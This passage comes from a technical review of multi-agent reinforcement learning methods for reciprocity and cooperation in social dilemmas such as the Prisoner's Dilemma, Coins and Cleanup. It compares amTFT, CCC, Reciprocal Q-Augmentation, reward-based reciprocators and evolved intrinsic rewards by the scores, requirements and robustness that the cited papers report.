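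Retaliation doesn't prevent defections by a partner that can't learn. If such a partner occasionally defects by accident, retaliation only moves points from the partner to the agent, and the agent gains fewer than the partner loses.

When an imitator in Cleanup retaliates by staying away from the river, it also harms players who have been cleaning, and they may then have less reason to continue. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* models a related problem, in which a player's experience with one neighbour affects how it treats the others. Without crosstalk, strict tit-for-tat gives reciprocators the largest advantage over a lone constant defector. With some crosstalk, a more forgiving strategy does best, but with a lot of it, the best level of forgiveness falls again. The more neighbours each player has, the less forgiving the group can be before the defector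 comes out ahead. This is a reason to be cautious about applying two-player results to groups of five.

### Own score or joint welfare

Whether tit-for-tat does well depends on how success is measured. It can never earn more than its partner, and it won Axelrod's first tournament only because entrants were ranked by total points. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, re-ranked the 15 programs by the number of opponents each had outscored. Tit-for-tat came last, and the two rankings were essentially unrelated. They also tried keeping total points but splitting the programs into three groups whose winners met in a final. Across all 756,756 possible groupings, tit-for-tat won 11% of the time, and the most successful program won 30%.

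The same issue arises in the tournament by Lee and colleagues. They rank agents by each agent's own reward, which makes sense if the goal is an agent that earns as much as possible. Averaging their Prisoner's Dilemma pairings in other ways gives different results. The last column uses the lower of the two players' scores in each pairing. The version of LOLA shown here has to model its opponent.

| Entrant | Own score | Partners' score | Total | Poorer player's score |
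|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 2.18 | 1.85 | 4.03 | 1.71 |
| LOLA | 1.96 | 1.93 | 3.89 | 1.87 |
| SHAPER | 1.94 | 1.61 | 3.55 | 1.58 |
| M-FOS | 1.91 | 1.35 | 3.26 | 1.35 |
| Reciprocator | 1.64 | 2.39 | 4.03 | 1.64 |
| Selfish learner | 1.64 | 3.03 | 4.67 | 1.53 |

The Reciprocator ranked seventh of the nine entrants by its own score, tied with DUOS for second by total score, and ranked third by the poorer player's score. Its partners scored higher with it than with any other entrant except the selfish learner.

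The total is a poor standard by itself, because the selfish learner ranks first by being easy to exploit, not by being cooperative. An exploiter and its victim together get 5 points per round, nearly as much as the 6 that two cooperators get. By the end of its matches with DUOS, the selfish learner cooperated in 93% of rounds and DUOS in only 16%. Over the whole series, the selfish learner averaged 0.90 points per round, less than it would have got from constant mutual defection.

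A similar split appears with language models. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), two selfish learners averaged 1 point each in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When a shaper replaced one of them, the shaper averaged 2.98 points and its partner 1.01, so the shaper got almost all of the gain.

Zhou and colleagues object to this kind of success because it favours whoever has more computing power, and they worry that it would widen existing gaps in resources. An agent that takes the larger share can also earn less than it would by being generous. In the experiments with people, the generous strategies earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones because their partners cooperated much more.

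If the aim is an agent that other people's agents can safely deal with, it should be judged by the two players' total score and the lower-scoring player's score, rather than by its own score. By that combined standard, the Reciprocator does respectably in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and much better than its official rank suggests. It still does poorly in Stag Hunt, where both it and its partners did badly, and when paired with the selfish learner, which gained mostly by exploiting the Reciprocator that was supposed to be teaching it.

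## Getting reciprocity without a reciprocity reward

An agent with a reciprocity reward has to learn how to cooperate, how to retaliate and when to do each, usually while its partner is learning too. A programmer can instead train a cooperative policy and a defecting policy separately and write a rule for choosing between them, or change the training conditions so that agents learn to reciprocate without being rewarded for it.

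### Switching between two trained policies

Lerer and Peysakhovich built their agent for Coins, *approximate Markov tit-for-tat* (amTFT), from two policies trained in advance. Agents trained on a shared group reward supply the cooperative policy, and selfish learners supply the defecting one. In play, amTFT starts with the cooperative policy and repeats three steps:

1. It estimates how much the partner gained by its latest action, compared with the action the cooperative policy would have chosen in the partner's place.
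2. It adds this gain, called the *debit*, to a running total.
3. If the total passes a threshold, it plays the defecting policy for $k$ steps. It then clears the total and returns to cooperation, whatever the partner did in the meantime.

To estimate the debit, the program simulates many copies of the game. In half of them the partner takes its actual action, in the other half it takes the cooperative one, and both players cooperate from then on. The debit, $d$, is the difference in the partner's average reward. The program then chooses $k$ so that

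$$V_{\text{partner}}(\text{cooperate}) - V_{\text{partner}}(\text{defect for } k \text{ steps, then cooperate}) > \alpha d,$$

where $\alpha$ is a safety margin above 1. (The paper prints the two values in the opposite order, which would make the condition impossible to meet.)

amTFT can deter partners that tit-for-tat can't, because the length of its punishment can be chosen. With Axelrod's payoffs and a discount factor of 0.6, a partner does best against tit-for-tat by alternating between defection and cooperation. Defecting once gains it 2 points. One round of punishment reduces its later payoff by 1.2 points, two rounds by 1.92 and three rounds by 2.35, so three rounds are enough to deter it. If the discount factor is one half or less, no punishment is long enough.

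In this example, a partner that always defects exploits the agent in one round out of every four, because the agent returns to cooperation unconditionally. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising $\alpha$ after each punishment.

In Coins, two amTFT agents averaged 63 points each, close to the 68 of two agents that always cooperate. Against amTFT, a partner got 65 points by always using the cooperative policy and 32 by always using the defecting one. Against an agent that always cooperated, it got 68 by cooperating and 109 by defecting. When amTFT faced a defector, it scored 16 points less than a selfish agent would have, whereas a constant cooperator scored 58 less.

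These results depend on amTFT tracking what its partner gains rather than which actions its partner takes. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested an agent that defected forever once its partner took an action its own cooperative policy would not have chosen. Two such agents averaged 2 points each, the same as two selfish ones. Two cooperators may take different routes to the same coin, and this agent treats the difference as a defection. In that case, amTFT records a debit of about zero, because neither route benefits the partner at amTFT's expense.

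In the test most relevant to a comparison with reciprocity rewards, Lerer and Peysakhovich fixed amTFT's behaviour and trained a new selfish learner against it in Coins. The learner came to cooperate, and both players scored more than two selfish agents do. The same training failed in a version of the video game Pong because the learner's algorithm was unstable at the discount rate needed to teach it cooperation.

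The method needs both policies, the partner's rewards and a simulator in advance. A trained network can replace the simulator, but cooperators never take each other's coins, so a network trained only on cooperative play has no data on theft. The niceness network similarly has little data on actions the innovator rarely takes. Lerer and Peysakhovich got a network to work in place of the simulator by adding selfish and random play to its training data, though it maintained cooperation less well than simulation did.

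### Judging a partner by results

An agent can't calculate a debit for actions it doesn't see. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, therefore use the same two policies but switch according to the agent's own past rewards. Their agent, CCC for short, cooperates while its average reward is above

$$T = (1-\alpha)\,\rho_{CC} + \alpha\,\rho_{CD}.$$

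Here $\rho_{CC}$ is the agent's reward per step when both players cooperate, $\rho_{CD}$ is its reward when it cooperates and its partner defects, and $\alpha$ sets how lenient the agent is.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, an $\alpha$ of 0.05 gives a threshold of −1.1. A partner that defects in just under 5% of rounds keeps the agent's average payoff above that threshold and never faces retaliation. Each round also changes the average less as the game goes on. After 20 rounds of mutual cooperation, two defections by the partner are enough to make the agent defect, but after 100 rounds it takes six. The partner can then restore cooperation by cooperating for two rounds while the agent defects, which raises the agent's average. Peysakhovich and Lerer compare this to giving flowers to apologise.

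CCC was tested in Fishery, a game where two players fish on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. A young fish is worth 1 point, but if a player leaves it alone, it swims across, matures, and is then worth 3 to the other player. CCC agents cooperated with cooperators and with each other, and they soon stopped cooperating with defectors.

Two versions of the Pong dilemma show how waiting for results hurts the agent. In the ordinary version, a player who scores gets 1 point and the other loses 2. In the risky version, the other player has a 10% chance of losing 20 points and otherwise loses nothing, so the average loss is still 2 points.

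| Game and agent | Score with a copy | Change in score from replacing a selfish agent against a defector | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, CCC | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| Ordinary, amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| Risky, CCC | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| Risky, amTFT | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In the ordinary game, CCC does at least as well as amTFT with much less computation. In the risky game, a partner does better by defecting against CCC, because in games of 1,000 steps the agent may take too long to detect that its rewards are low. However, in both versions CCC agents cooperate with copies of themselves better than amTFT agents do, probably because errors in amTFT's estimates sometimes make it punish a cooperator.

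CCC's long-run guarantee also requires that each pair of policies settle to a steady rate of reward, whatever the starting state. Harvest breaks this condition because a patch that players have picked bare stays bare for the rest of the episode.

### Answering in degrees

Both agents have only two responses, full cooperation and full defection. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, fill in the range between them by blending the two policies:

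$$\pi_w(a \mid s) = w\,\pi_C(a \mid s) + (1-w)\,\pi_D(a \mid s)$$

If the cooperative policy takes an action 80% of the time and the defecting policy takes it 20% of the time, a blend with $w = 0.5$ takes it 50% of the time.

A network with memory, trained on recordings of play, estimates the partner's $w$. The recordings come only from full cooperators and full defectors, but the network's output rises almost linearly as the partner's true $w$ goes from 0 to 1. The agent smooths these estimates over time and plays a blend slightly more cooperative than its partner's.

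That small addition solves a problem with the imitators' squared penalty, under which agents that all match one another would probably become less and less cooperative. If two agents start as full defectors and each sets its own $w$ to the other's plus 0.05, both reach full cooperation after 20 adjustments, provided they measure each other correctly. Against a constant defector, the agent's $w$ stays at 0.05 and it loses little.

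In both games that Wang and colleagues tested, pairs that started out defecting reached full cooperation. One of the games makes this easier because each player prefers a different fruit. A player that goes for its favourite therefore looks cooperative even if its policy is to take everything.

They also tested a partner that switched between cooperating and defecting. The agent earned more than a constant cooperator would have, and the pair earned more in total than if the agent had always defected. Both baselines are fairly easy to beat, and the detector became less accurate when the partner switched quickly.

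Blending a cooperative policy with a defecting one could work badly in a game like Cleanup, where cooperation and defection happen in different places. Peysakhovich and Lerer point out that an agent that mixes a policy of walking to one side of a room with a policy of walking to the other can end up in the middle, where it may get nothing. They suggest following each policy for a long stretch before switching.

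*Gradual tit-for-tat*, which Baumann (2022) proposes in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, avoids this by adjusting what the agent wants and not its individual moves. The agent maximises

$$V_{\text{self}} + \hat\beta\, V_{\text{partner}},$$

where $\hat\beta$ is its estimate of how much weight the partner puts on the agent's return. A weight of 0 makes the agent selfish and a weight of 1 makes it value both returns equally. The agent could estimate $\hat\beta$ from the partner's actions, by asking which weight would best explain them, or from its own recent rewards, as CCC does.

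A graded weight doesn't always produce graded behaviour. If the agent loses 1 point by cooperating and its partner gains 2, the agent cooperates whenever $\hat\beta$ is above one half. A weight of 0.4 leads to the same choice as a weight of 0, so in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma the method is another form of switching. Graded behaviour appears only in games with many possible favours, some of which lose the agent more points than others.

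The action-based estimate also changes slowly, because the formula treats the partner's weight as fixed and never discounts old evidence. A partner with a long record of cooperation could defect for some time before the estimate fell much. Baumann proposed this method without testing it in experiments and left the proof of a basic property for later.

### Adding the partner's point of view to the value function

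Morri and colleagues remove two of amTFT's requirements, the partner's rewards and the advance training. Their method, *Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (October 2026), trains both policies during play by changing the action value that each one maximises. First, a network learns to predict how the partner will respond to each action the agent might take. The cooperative policy then maximises

$$Q^C(s,a_i,a_j) = Q_i(s,a_i,a_j) + w\,Q_i(s,\hat a_j,a_i),$$

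where $\hat a_j$ is the predicted response. The second term is the perspective-taking term. It swaps the players' roles, so that the agent uses its own $Q$ to estimate how good the outcome would be for its partner. The defecting policy maximises the same expression with a minus sign in front of that term, so it tries to harm the partner as well as to earn points. In amTFT, by contrast, the defecting policy is merely selfish.

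Morri and colleagues use a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Counting only the current round, the agent compares these totals:

| Partner's predicted action | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | $3 + 3w$ | $4$ |
| Defects | $4w$ | $1 + w$ |

Cooperating is better in both rows if $w$ is above one third. The agent then cooperates even with a partner it expects to defect, so the perspective-taking term makes it altruistic rather than reciprocal.

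Its results against a selfish learner confirm this. The learner, trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) like the Reciprocator, averaged 3.7 points per round, while the purely cooperative agent averaged 0.7. These scores imply that the agent cooperated in about 97% of rounds and the learner in about 22%.

The agent reciprocates by testing for defection as it plays. It keeps a running total of how far its partner falls short of a cooperator. Once the total passes a threshold, the agent plays its defecting policy for $K$ steps, during which it doesn't measure the partner. It then resets the total to zero and returns to its cooperative policy.

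The programmer sets $K$ by hand instead of calculating it for each offence. In this game, the partner gains 1 point each time it defects against a cooperator and loses 2 in each round of mutual defection. When the threshold allows $n$ defections before punishment starts, constant defection is a losing strategy for a patient partner only if $K$ is greater than $n/2$.

With the switching rule, the same kind of learner cooperated almost perfectly. The table gives the two players' combined points per round:

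| Game | Best possible | Two PPO learners | PPO learner with an agent trained in advance | PPO learner with an agent that learns during play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. The player who names the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other player receives it minus 2. The results in the last column are the most impressive, because both players were learning at the same time and the agent never saw its partner's rewards.

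Switching helped less in CleanUp-Lite, a two-player version of Cleanup on a 4×5 grid in which players can also disable each other for a few steps. Two PPO learners earned a total of 14 ± 5 points, compared with 16 ± 2 when the switching agent replaced one of them and 18 ± 5 when the purely cooperative agent did. Given these margins of error over five runs, the order could be due to chance.

Still, switching might plausibly do worse in this game because a disabled partner can't clean, and the switching agent tried to disable its partner about twice as often as the purely cooperative one did. The PPO learner cleaned somewhat more with the switching agent, but the time spent on punishment may have cancelled out the benefit.

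### Reciprocity from varied training

Switching agents still need a programmer to write the rule for when to retaliate. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, leaves that to training. In every training episode, the program draws random weights for how much each agent cares about the others' points. Agent $i$ trains on

$$\hat r_i = \sum_j T_{ij}\, r_j,$$

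where the weights $T_{ij}$ are never negative and add up to 1. The agents see these weights only through random noise, and some get a clearer view than others. An agent that can't tell whether its partner is friendly has to find out from the partner's behaviour. After training, Baker tests the agents in the original game, where each one cares only about its own points and knows it.

The weights don't change during an episode, so an agent gets no extra reward for treating a helpful partner better than a harmful one. Yet in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to cooperate with copies of themselves, and they defected more often against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Agents trained only on their own points always defected.

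Baker then changed parts of the training to see which ones mattered:

- When both agents saw the same noisy weights, they learned to defect constantly.
- When they saw different noisy weights but were equally uncertain, they cooperated with each other but often cooperated with constant defectors too.
- When agents shared rewards equally and had no uncertainty, reciprocity never appeared.
- When agents never played against older versions of themselves, reciprocity was much less stable.

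These comparisons are good evidence that reciprocity comes from uncertainty about the partner and not just from shared rewards. But the measure used in the test of equal sharing is generous, because Baker counts a policy as reciprocal even if it defects only one more time in ten rounds against a defector than against a cooperator.

The method also produced a simple form of reputation. In a three-player version, two players chosen at random play each round while the third watches. Baker kept one agent out until the last round and then paired it with a player it had only observed. The agent usually cooperated if that player had cooperated with others and defected otherwise. The rewards and switching rules in the two-player experiments do not encourage an agent to respond to how its partner treats other players.

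Groups trained this way also earned about as much in Cleanup and Harvest as groups in earlier work. But uncertainty made no difference in those games, and Baker didn't test whether the agents reciprocated, so they may simply have learned to be generous.

This approach mainly requires controlling the training of the whole population, including access to every agent's rewards. Training can also take very long, and agents in a more complex survival game needed millions of episodes to form teams. Baker tested the trained agents against fixed partners but not against a selfish partner that was still learning, so it's unknown whether they could teach one to cooperate, as amTFT did in Coins.

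Evolution can also replace a hand-written reward. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, give agents an intrinsic reward from a small network,

$$u = v^{\top} \max(0,\; W^{\top} f + b).$$

The inputs $f$ are all the players' smoothed incomes, as in inequity aversion. The program evolves the numbers in $W$, $b$ and $v$ by copying the more successful networks and making small random changes to them. Meanwhile, 50 agents learn by ordinary reinforcement learning and play Cleanup or Harvest in groups of five.

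When each agent had its own reward network, selected for that agent's own score, groups in Cleanup did no better than selfish learners. A network that makes its agent generous lowers that agent's score, so it tends to die out. When all five players shared a network selected for the group's total score, they did about as well as agents with hand-designed inequity aversion. Individual networks also worked if the program grouped cooperative agents together, but that requires a reliable measure of who is cooperative.

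The networks that evolved in Cleanup seem to reward agents mainly when other players earn points. That is closer to altruism than reciprocity, and Wang and colleagues leave the evolution of reciprocity to future work. Their result shows that programmers don't have to tune a social reward by hand, but it gives no evidence that the agents would resist a selfish newcomer.

### Rewards compared with switching

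The methods differ in what they need, how finely they respond and how easily a partner can learn from the response:

| Method | Needed in advance | Response | Players in the main tests | Clarity to the partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching reward | A hand-written score, or players with the same actions and payoffs | Graded | 2 and 5 | Gradual and somewhat delayed |
| Reciprocator | Access to all actions and rewards | Graded | 2 | Fades once the partner is predictable |
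| amTFT | Two policies, the partner's rewards, usually a simulator | All or nothing | 2 | Sharp, with a length that fits the offence |
| CCC | Two policies and their expected rewards | All or nothing | 2 | Sharp but sometimes late |
| Cooperation-degree detector | Two policies and labelled recordings | Graded | 2 | Lags when the partner changes |
| Gradual tit-for-tat | An agreed measure of joint welfare, a model of the partner | Graded in some games | None | Untested |
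| Reciprocal Q-Augmentation | Players with the same actions and similar payoffs | All or nothing | 2 | Sharp in simple games |
| Random social preferences | Control of everyone's training | Learned | 2 and 3 for reciprocity | Varies between training runs |
| Evolved rewards | Control of everyone's training, all rewards | Graded | 5 | Not measured |

The arguments for switching are that it is clear and hard to exploit. A program can be designed to punish a partner by more than the partner gained from defecting, whereas an agent with a reciprocity reward may learn a response too weak to deter defection. The switching rule also still applies when the partner becomes predictable, unlike the Reciprocator's reward. The best evidence for switching is amTFT's performance in Coins, where the imitators reached only partial cooperation. Eccles and colleagues concede that if an agent can learn purely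 cooperative and defecting policies in advance, it helps to use them for "precise and extreme reciprocity".

That comparison favours amTFT, however, because its teacher had finished training before its partner started, while the imitators had to learn alongside theirs. Eccles and colleagues also gave no numerical comparison, because they had rebuilt Coins for their experiments. Morri and colleagues' results suggest that advance training isn't essential in the simplest games, since their agent did equally well in the Prisoner's Dilemma without it. In the Traveler's Dilemma, which has nine actions instead of two, the agent with advance training did better, although the margins of error overlap.

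Eccles and colleagues argue that rewards have three advantages: agents can learn them during play, use them to respond to partial cooperation, and use them in larger groups. The first advantage is weaker now that Morri and colleagues can train both policies during play. The second matters most when cooperating means doing a share of joint work, as in Cleanup, because a partner that does half its share deserves neither full cooperation nor full defection.

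Group size is the strongest argument for a reciprocity reward. Eccles and colleagues' imitators raised returns in five-player Cleanup and Harvest, while the tests of switching described here all used two players. One practical reason is that a group may have no single cooperative policy to train in advance, because the most helpful action depends on what everyone else does. If three players are already cleaning the river, a fourth cleaner may add little. Punishment is also harder to aim at a single player in a group. This argument supports only matching rewards, because Zhou and colleagues tested the Reciprocator only in pairs.

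A direct comparison of the two approaches would need to use the same game, partners and amount of training. Zhou and colleagues didn't play their agent against amTFT, and Morri and colleagues compared theirs with standard learning algorithms, not with agents that have a reciprocity reward.
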